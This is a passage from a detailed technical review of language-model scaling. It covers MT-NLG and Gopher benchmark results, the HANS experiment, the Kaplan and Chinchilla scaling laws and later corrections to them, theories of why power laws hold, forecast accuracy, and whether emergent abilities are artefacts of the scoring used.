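| Winogrande | 70.0 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| PIQA | 79.9 | 82.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| BoolQ | 70.2 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |

The average gain was about 2.6 points, as the trend predicted. But the match depends entirely on BoolQ. Without it, the average gain is 1.5 points against an expected 2.5, which suggests diminishing returns. BoolQ scores had been erratic before, too. The versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored about 70% on it. A constant gain per doubling is also a crude assumption, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and has to level off. These scores fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic reading of MT-NLG.

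### Six sizes, one body of text

Two months after the MT-NLG announcement, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported a much better experiment. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had built six models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, the largest of which was called Gopher. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text, so the differences between them come almost entirely from size and the compute that goes with it.

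The DeepMind team tested the models on 152 tasks, including 57 exam subjects from the MMLU benchmark and 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. For each task, they compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models, usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters.

| Gopher's improvement over the best smaller model | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None, or a lower score | 16 |
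| Up to 25% | 57 |
| More than 25% | 79 |

These are relative improvements, so a rise from 40% to 50% correct counts as a 25% improvement. They also come from a 39-fold increase in parameters, from the 7.1-billion model to Gopher. Tripling a model's size would bring much less. DeepMind trained no models of intermediate size, so the comparison can't show whether scores rose steadily or jumped at some point.

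Size helped most in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. The largest relative gain was in identifying figures of speech, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7%. Mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense improved much less. Gopher did worse than a smaller model on abstract algebra, high-school mathematics and a task about the order of events.

The small gains have different causes. The smaller models were already fairly good at common sense, which left less room for improvement. They were not already good at mathematics and logic, but Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Their judgment was about larger models with the same training, so a different kind of training could still succeed.

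In FEVER, a fact-checking test, a model reads a claim and decides whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. When Rae and colleagues' models had to rely on memory, the larger ones were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those with too little evidence. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply. That fits the overall pattern, in which scores improved more in subjects that depend on knowledge than in those that depend on reasoning.

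Gopher's results also show that scores can change a lot for reasons other than size. On RACE-h it scored 71.6%, nearly 24 points more than MT-NLG, with about half the parameters and 60% of the compute. MT-NLG, which is three times the size of GPT-3, had scored only 1.1 points higher than GPT-3 on the same test. Smith and colleagues point out that DeepMind used a different prompt, and the training text was also different. Size mattered too, because DeepMind's 7.1-billion-parameter model scored only 30.6% after training on the same text as Gopher. Gopher still scored far below the specialist, which combines several fine-tuned versions of ALBERT, a model with just 223 million parameters.

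MMLU shows a similar gap. Gopher got 60.0% of the questions right and GPT-3 got 43.9%, although Gopher is only 1.6 times as large. In September 2021, competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best score would reach 57.1% by June 2022, so progress was faster than they predicted. MT-NLG still had small leads on other benchmarks. It beat Gopher in all four zero-shot comparisons that Smith and colleagues list, by between 0.2 points on PIQA and 2.8 on Winogrande.

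### Grammar or word-matching: the HANS experiment

Fine-tuned models often answer test questions correctly by relying on accidental patterns in their training examples, and then fail on questions where those patterns don't hold. Brown and colleagues had hoped that few-shot testing would reduce this problem, since it gives a model little chance to learn such patterns. Smith and colleagues checked this with the HANS benchmark.

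Each HANS question gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first. The second sentence reuses words from the first, so a model that only looks for shared words always answers yes. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains the words "the lawyer danced" but doesn't imply that the lawyer danced. The test has 1,000 questions for each of 30 grammatical patterns. The correct answer is yes for half of the patterns and no for the rest, so a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

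MT-NLG scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt, 60.0% with one, and 73.2% in the few-shot setting. GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, never did much better than guessing, however many examples it had. But not all of MT-NLG's improvement was in grammar. Without examples, it gave only 70% of its probability to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and it strongly preferred one of them. With two examples, it gave them 100% of its probability, and the preference was weaker.

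NVIDIA's blog post gives different HANS scores of 60.7%, 64.9% and 70.2%. The scores for the other eight tests are the same in the blog post and the paper, so the developers probably changed their procedure for HANS before they wrote the paper. The zero-shot score changed by 9 points, which is more than any of MT-NLG's few-shot gains over GPT-3.

The choice of examples also had a large effect. In most of the experiment, the developers used only examples whose grammatical patterns differed from the one in the question. Adding more than a few of these examples tended to lower accuracy, and only the fully trained MT-NLG benefited from the extra ones. When the developers allowed some examples to match the question's pattern, more examples helped substantially. The model was therefore learning from the particular kind of sentence it saw, much as a fine-tuned model does. Smith and colleagues concluded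 that few-shot prompting does not automatically prevent a model from learning too narrowly.

Accuracy depended even on the answers in the examples. With two examples, it rose from 70.2% to 73% when the developers used only examples where the second sentence followed from the first. The few-shot score in the paper may include this adjustment. When they also corrected for the model's tendency to favor one answer, accuracy reached as high as 78.6%. The model's parameters didn't change, so a low score can mean that the testers haven't found the right prompt.

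Smith and colleagues concluded that benchmark scores, despite their individual faults, "in aggregate indeed correlate well with language understanding", because HANS accuracy rose with size and training, as the other scores did. This evidence is thin. They compared only GPT-2, a model about 350 times smaller, with MT-NLG at various points in its training, and almost any two abilities that improve during training would appear correlated in such a comparison. They also concluded, in some tension with this, that MT-NLG still relied on surface cues such as shared words and phrases. That conclusion has more direct support.

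The results for individual patterns support both views in part. With 32 examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 99.3% after a correction for the model's preferred answer. The highest score came from sentences with "and" where the right answer was no. On the corresponding sentences where the right answer was yes, the model got only 45.6%, so it was mostly just answering no. But it did well in both directions on clauses that follow a verb, with 81.9% where the answer was yes and 79.5% where it was no. This required recognising that what someone *knew* is true, while what someone *thought* may not be.

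MT-NLG scored lowest on sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which doesn't imply that the managers heard the secretary. People stumble over these too. Few people would hesitate over whether "the secretary and the lawyers called the president" means that the secretary called the president, but MT-NLG got most questions of this kind wrong. Smith and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that human intuition may be a poor guide to what is easy for a language model.

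## How predictably the training loss falls with parameters, data and compute

Training loss is a steadier measure than a benchmark score because it averages over millions of predictions and doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt. The argument's first premise is that this loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. By 2021 researchers had formulas for predicting the loss, though the one most of them used was a poor guide.

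### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, most of them at OpenAI. The loss followed three formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N and D are again parameters and tokens, and C is the training compute in petaFLOP/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). Each formula holds only when the other quantities are not the bottleneck, and the third also requires the best model size for each amount of compute. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning, but the exponents show how quickly the loss falls as each quantity grows.

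These formulas are *power laws*, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Going from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to MT-NLG's 530 billion should cut the loss by about 8%, if nothing else limits the model. Doubling the data cuts it by about 6%. The loss falls most slowly with compute. Ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

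These improvements require large increases in scale, but their regularity impressed people. The trends held over six or more orders of magnitude in model size and compute. Design mattered surprisingly little by comparison, and a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model. The loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with the loss on web text.

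Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The field followed this advice, and developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each, even though the largest of these models is about three times the size of the smallest.

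The same paper includes a less-noticed warning that the trends "must eventually level off", since the loss can't go to zero. The formulas also contradict each other at large enough scales. Under the recommended split, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Microsoft and NVIDIA trained MT-NLG with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 9,900 petaFLOP/s-days, which is roughly the central estimate for compute.

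### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found the flaw in the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They varied model size and data independently to find which split between the two gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. A model with that split is called *compute-optimal*.

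They estimated the answer in three ways. First, they trained each model size on four different amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. A small model sees a lot of text for the money and a large one sees little, so the loss plotted against size forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

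L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the five constants by minimising the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, with a method that gives outliers little weight. This gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

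Compute is 6 × N × D, so adding 1% to the parameters (N) takes the same extra compute as adding 1% to the tokens (D). The first lowers the loss by about 1% of αA/N^α, and the second by about 1% of βB/D^β. At the best split these two gains are equal, because otherwise a developer could lower the loss further by moving compute from one to the other. For MT-NLG, αA/N^α is 0.014 and βB/D^β is 0.072, so an extra 1% of text would have lowered the loss five times as much as an extra 1% of parameters.

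When α and β are close, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute then means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The first two methods gave almost exactly this scaling, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

To test the prediction, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as their Gopher model but had a quarter of the parameters. The table shows the published formula's results for Chinchilla, Gopher, GPT-3 and MT-NLG.

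| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

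MT-NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, which lowers its predicted loss by 0.019, but it was trained on 10% less text, which raises the loss by 0.008. The net reduction is about 0.6%, compared with the 8% predicted by the 2020 formula for parameters alone. Limited data added six times as much to the predicted loss as limited parameters did, but Microsoft and NVIDIA had used their extra compute to add parameters. Chinchilla used about two-thirds as much compute as MT-NLG, and its predicted loss is 0.054 lower.

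The losses in the table are estimates of what each model would have reached on DeepMind's text, using DeepMind's tokens, rather than measurements on a common test. MT-NLG's developers measured a loss of 1.85 on their own held-out text, which doesn't contradict the table's 1.99 because the text and tokens were different. The smallest differences in the table also mean little, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs with different random seeds, which is more than the predicted gap between GPT-3 and MT-NLG.

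Gopher and Chinchilla offer a cleaner comparison, because DeepMind trained both on nearly the same mix of text. The older and newer formulas also gave opposite predictions about which would have the lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formula combining N and D, with their constants, gives a loss of 1.63 for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla. (It gives MT-NLG the lowest loss of the four models, 1.61.) But Chinchilla predicted the text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test material, and had a lower perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against 7.75). It also answered 67.6% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, 7.6 percentage points more than Gopher, and beat MT-NLG on four of the five zero-shot tests of common sense and reading that both were given.

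Some of that gain may not come from the better split. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with an improved version of the Adam updating procedure, which lowers the loss by itself. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which makes it more likely that some of the test text was included. Hoffmann and colleagues mention both problems, and they had only these two runs at full scale. But a smaller experiment also supports the better split. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, they trained one model at the best size under the 2020 law, about 4.7 billion parameters, and one at the best size under their own analysis, about 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

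By their estimate, a model of 520 billion parameters is the right choice only with 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 times the compute of MT-NLG, and 11 trillion tokens of text. For the compute that Microsoft and NVIDIA had, 20 tokens per parameter implies a model of about 85 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.92.

### What the irreducible part changes

Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their 2020 laws because they saw no sign of a floor in their data, though they knew the true curve had one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simple reason for including it. A model has no earlier text from which to predict a document's first token, so the best it can do is learn how often documents begin with each token. This leaves an error that no amount of training removes.

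If the floor, E, is 1.69 and GPT-3's loss is 2.00, no amount of compute will halve that loss. But the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls much faster than the total. Pearce and Song calculate that it falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose constants one uses, rather than 0.05. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third but barely changes the total, so both enthusiasts and critics can cite these results.

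How much avoidable loss remains depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers estimate E from the fit, and small changes to the fit change the estimate.

### Checking the formulas

Three groups re-examined this work in 2024. They confirmed the advice to use more text but revised some of the numbers behind it.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the data to check the fitted formula, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. One reason was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The other was a bug, confirmed by the DeepMind authors, that stopped the fitting program before it reached the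 best answer. The bug also explains why the reported confidence intervals for the exponents were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs.

Their corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it removes an awkward inconsistency. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20 and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. The corrected ones also give about 20.

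With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3, 1.99 for MT-NLG and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The order is the same, but Chinchilla's lead over MT-NLG shrinks from 0.054 to 0.021. The correction also overturns the popular claim that even an infinitely large model trained on MT-NLG's 270 billion tokens would do worse than Chinchilla. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for such a model, which is higher than its prediction for Chinchilla. The corrected formula also predicts 1.95, but this is now lower than Chinchilla's 1.97. MT-NLG still had far too little text for its size, but adding parameters helps more than the original constants suggest.

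The estimate of the floor also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. MT-NLG's avoidable loss is 0.30 by the first figure and 0.18 by the second. How far language modelling can still improve is therefore uncertain, by more than the difference in loss between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's error on its learning-rate schedule, a plausible explanation that seems to be mostly wrong. The learning rate should fall towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their measurements of short runs came from models whose learning rate had hardly dropped. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives a similar explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and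 then corrected one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent a, where the best model size for compute C grows as C^a, for one of their two collections of text. Each row includes the corrections above it, except that the last drops the learning-rate decay again.

| Correction | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| None (the 2020 procedure) | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's output layer | 0.71 |
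| Shorten the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and β₂ for each model size | 0.50 |

(The 2020 study's raw estimate was 0.88, which its authors lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.) Matching the decay hardly changed the exponent. The errors that mattered all affected small models more than large ones. For instance, the output layer accounts for about 10% of the arithmetic in the largest models Porian and colleagues trained, but around 90% in the smallest. The warm-up was so long that some small models reached their best trade-off before it ended.

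Pearce and Song reached a compatible answer mostly by simulation. The 2020 study left out *embedding* parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a model with 10 million other parameters, this table makes up about half the total, but in a model like GPT-3 its share is negligible. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate results for models as small as those in the 2020 study, then counted parameters without the embeddings, as that study had. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula itself implies about 0.5. As a check, they trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

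This episode shows that a curve can fit the data well and still extrapolate badly. The 2020 curves were smooth, covered many orders of magnitude and fitted very well, but they led the field to build models several times too large. A bias at the small end of a curve changes the slope of the fitted line, so the error grows with the distance from the data.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested whether miscounted parameters would also undermine the newer result. The parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' described dimensions, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the ratio but kept it steady as compute grew. Adding a constant to every count, which affects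 small models most, made the ratio falsely appear to change with compute, much as the missing embeddings had. The result therefore holds up under realistic counting errors. But the paper reanalyzed DeepMind's old runs, so it can't show whether the ratio holds for other text or far more compute.

There is some evidence that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Before training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, Meta ran its own scaling experiment and extrapolated to an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Twenty tokens per parameter is a sensible starting point, but a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training will measure the ratio again.

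### Why a power law?

Nobody has derived these formulas from first principles with the right constants for real text. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their laws. Several explanations have appeared since, and they differ in what they imply about scaling further.

Hoffmann and colleagues took the shape of their formula from statistics. A model with N parameters can't represent the ideal predictor exactly, and training on a single pass over D tokens can't find the best model of that size. For simple networks and training procedures, mathematicians have shown that these two errors shrink about as fast as 1/√N and 1/√D. The measured exponents are about a third rather than a half, so the errors shrink more slowly than that. On this view nothing special happens at large scale, and better models or training methods might raise the exponents,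 which Hoffmann and colleagues named as a goal.

A second explanation is geometric. Suppose that texts can vary in d independent ways, and that a model does well on a new text when it has learned from similar ones. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples on a line, and 2^d times as many in a space of d dimensions. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent that gets smaller as d grows. Yasaman Bahri and others, including Kaplan, developed this idea and showed that a similar argument works for parameters. It implies that the exponent depends on the data, so a bigger model of the same kind would not change it, but a different kind of data might have a larger one.

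Other theories start from the fact that some things in language are common and most are rare. Marcus Hutter published a simple version in 2021, and Eric Michaud and colleagues a more detailed one in 2023. In this account, prediction depends on many separate facts and skills, and the k-th most useful is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). If a model learns the most useful ones first and has room for n of them, the loss from those it still lacks is roughly proportional to 1/n^a, which is a power law even though the model learns each skill all at once. With a equal to 0.34, doubling the number of skills cuts the avoidable loss by about a fifth. If this account is right, the curve will stay smooth as long as there are rarer things to learn and enough text to learn them from. A model could also gain a skill that matters a great deal to some people while its loss barely changes.

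In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore proposed that the loss falls as models grow because the features they store interfere less with one another. A model's *width* is the length of the list of numbers it passes from layer to layer. A model represents many more features of language than this list has numbers, so the features overlap and interfere. The interference between randomly chosen directions falls as one over the width, and the loss falls with it. Pearce and Song show that the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width if the model's proportions stay the same. The loss should therefore fall as N^(−1/3), which is very close to the measured exponent of 0.34, although one matching exponent is weak evidence for a theory. If the theory is right, this source of improvement should run out once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own direction.

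Since all these accounts produce power laws, the good fit of a power law does little to decide between them. Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length survey of deep-learning theory, that one observed regularity can have several incompatible idealised explanations, and that a scaling law may summarise results without explaining their cause. The theories somewhat support the first premise, because none of them gives a reason to expect the loss to suddenly stop falling just beyond the current largest model. They do give reasons to expect the improvement to end gradually at some point, but they can't predict at what scale.

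### How well forecasts have held up

Because the theory is unsettled, the track record of forecasts matters more. The longest extrapolation reported by a developer is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, its researchers trained small versions with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute and c is the irreducible loss. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of its results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

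That is strong evidence for the first premise. By comparison, GPT-3 extended the earlier trend by a factor of about 100, and Chinchilla used about 200 times the largest budget in DeepMind's valley experiment. It comes with some reservations. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which isn't public, and published neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. A company is also more likely to publish a forecast that worked. (OpenAI forecast some task scores as well, which is a harder problem.)

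The most detailed public test is *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Meta. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large sets of training runs and used it to predict larger, held-out runs. Within the range of the data, the average error was 0.8% of the loss. For models that were both larger and trained on more text, it was 2.5% in one set and 5.2% in the other.

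Errors of a few percent matter more than their size suggests, because most of the loss is irreducible and easy to predict. On a loss of 2.0, an error of 2.5% is 0.05, about the size of Chinchilla's predicted advantage over MT-NLG. An error of 5.2% is about a third of the gap between GPT-3's loss and the irreducible loss, as calculated from the published constants.

The errors are systematic. They are largest where parameters and tokens are badly out of proportion, in one direction or the other. The Chinchilla formula adds two separate penalties, so it assumes that extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Videau and colleagues found that it's worth more to the large one. They let the two penalties interact with one extra exponent, k:

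L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This version predicted the far-off runs in the second set to within 0.7%. In the first set the error fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%, and the two tests contained only three and seven runs, so the new formula isn't settled either. It does matter for the MT-NLG numbers, because that model had half a token per parameter, which is in the region where the original formula is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs with even less text per parameter because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of comparable runs.

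The choice of formula affects the predicted loss less than it affects the recommended model size and amount of data. According to Videau and colleagues, at the compute levels of today's largest models, the two versions differ by a factor of 100 in the best number of tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of compute, that is a tenfold difference in model size. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size wastes no more than 20% of the compute, but a tenfold error is far outside that range.

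In practice, developers avoid much of this trouble by fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters and extrapolating from small models to large ones, as OpenAI seems to have done. The small models also have to be well tuned. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss a lot for small models and only slightly for large ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make the loss seem to fall faster with scale than it does, which makes the forecast too optimistic.

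All these forecasts hold the method and the kind of text fixed while the scale changes. Under those conditions, and when parameters and data grow together, the first premise has held up well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It does not address whether there will be enough new text for data to keep pace with parameters. It also applies only to pretraining, while reinforcement learning, a growing share of the work, uses a different measure of success.

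### Why the number of parameters now says less

In 2021, the size of a dense model was a fair guide to its training compute, because nearly all developers trained on about 300 billion tokens. Since then, developers have varied the number of tokens much more and have also built models that aren't dense.

Many developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this overtraining as deliberate. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter. By the 6 × N × D formula, this took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, over 80% of the compute used to train MT-NLG, which is 66 times the size. The corrected Chinchilla formula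 gives a loss of 2.02 for the Llama model and 1.99 for MT-NLG, but neither figure is reliable because both models are so far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

The other change is the spread of mixture-of-experts models, for which N is ambiguous because they use only some of their parameters on each token. Hoffmann and colleagues already mention two such models, with 1.2 trillion and 1.7 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as MT-NLG. Neither the total number of parameters nor the number active on each token is the right value to put into the formula. For example, the mixture-of-experts model that Microsoft's engineers trained on the MT-NLG data was equivalent to a dense model with a size between those two numbers. How this equivalence changes with scale is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which the advantage over dense models shrank as models grew, but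 they point out that the study trained every model on the same number of tokens and so may have underestimated the benefit.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about a quarter more than MT-NLG. It uses only 37 billion of them on each token, a fourteenth of what MT-NLG used. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, 55 times as many as MT-NLG, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times MT-NLG's compute.

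## Whether a falling loss predicts scores on tasks

The loss formulas forecast how well a model will predict text, but not whether it can add two numbers, write a working program or pass an exam, which is what people want from it. The argument therefore needs its second premise, that a falling loss brings predictably better scores on tasks. The evidence for this premise is much more mixed than the evidence for the first.

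### How a smooth loss can give a sudden score

Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer, which counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. A per-token accuracy of 0.80 then gives a score of 11%, 0.90 gives 35% and 0.95 gives 60%. The table adds two weaker models. The loss per token is −ln p, which falls by about half from each row to the next.

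| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.01% | 5.9 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

If the loss on these answers follows a power law, each row takes the same multiple of scale. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would almost certainly score zero and the next one about 1%. A researcher with only those two models would probably conclude that the task was beyond them, and the third model would come as a surprise. Yet the number of wrong tokens falls steadily all the way down. For an answer of L tokens, the general rule is

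score ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss per token),

so longer answers make the rise later and steeper.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. They usually give a full point if the model puts the most probability on the right option, and nothing otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.30 to 0.49 doesn't change the score, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the full point. The score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same scale. If the questions vary in difficulty, the score will rise gradually.

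### The reported jumps

Real models sometimes behave like the third column of the table. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and Gopher scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, success rose very little as the size grew a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

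Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared this with the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Any one task accounts for a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over. For example, if one token in a million were part of the answer to a sum, a model could go from guessing digits to perfect arithmetic while its overall loss changed only in the sixth decimal place.

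The addition scores look less abrupt when converted to the share of digits that are correct. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits. That is still a steep rise, but the smaller models were already doing better than the 10% expected from guessing digits at random.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They list about two dozen examples, including techniques as well as tasks. One such technique is *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only in models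 with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

Some of the most striking cases came from PaLM, a dense 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022. PaLM was barely larger than MT-NLG, but Google trained it on far more text, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, about three times as much as MT-NLG. Google reported that scores on many BIG-bench tasks rose steeply between the 62-billion-parameter version and the full model. PaLM also did better than guessing on the word-meaning test WiC, which GPT-3 and Chinchilla had failed to do when given one solved example. OpenAI's researchers had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it reads text only from left to right, and had suggested a model that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, so more scale was enough to beat guessing without that change.

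This encouraged believers in scaling, since a failure that had looked like a limit of the method went away with more compute. But it also showed a problem for forecasting, because nothing in the earlier WiC scores had pointed to the improvement. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing but GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, did not, although both had more than twice as many parameters. Better training text may explain the difference. On dozens of other tasks, many of them involving abstract reasoning, even the largest PaLM did no better than guessing.

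It is hard to know how sudden the PaLM jumps were, because the full model used about eight times as much compute as the next largest, with no model in between. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) argues more generally that when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but fast rise will look like a sudden jump.

### Are the jumps in the models or in the scoring?

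Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from researchers' choice of scoring rule. They began with essentially the calculation in the ten-token example and tested it in three ways.

They first had four models of the GPT-3 type, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement was smooth. When they generated many more test questions, even the small models got some answers entirely right, more often than chance would allow, so these models' earlier scores of zero came partly from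 tests that were too short.

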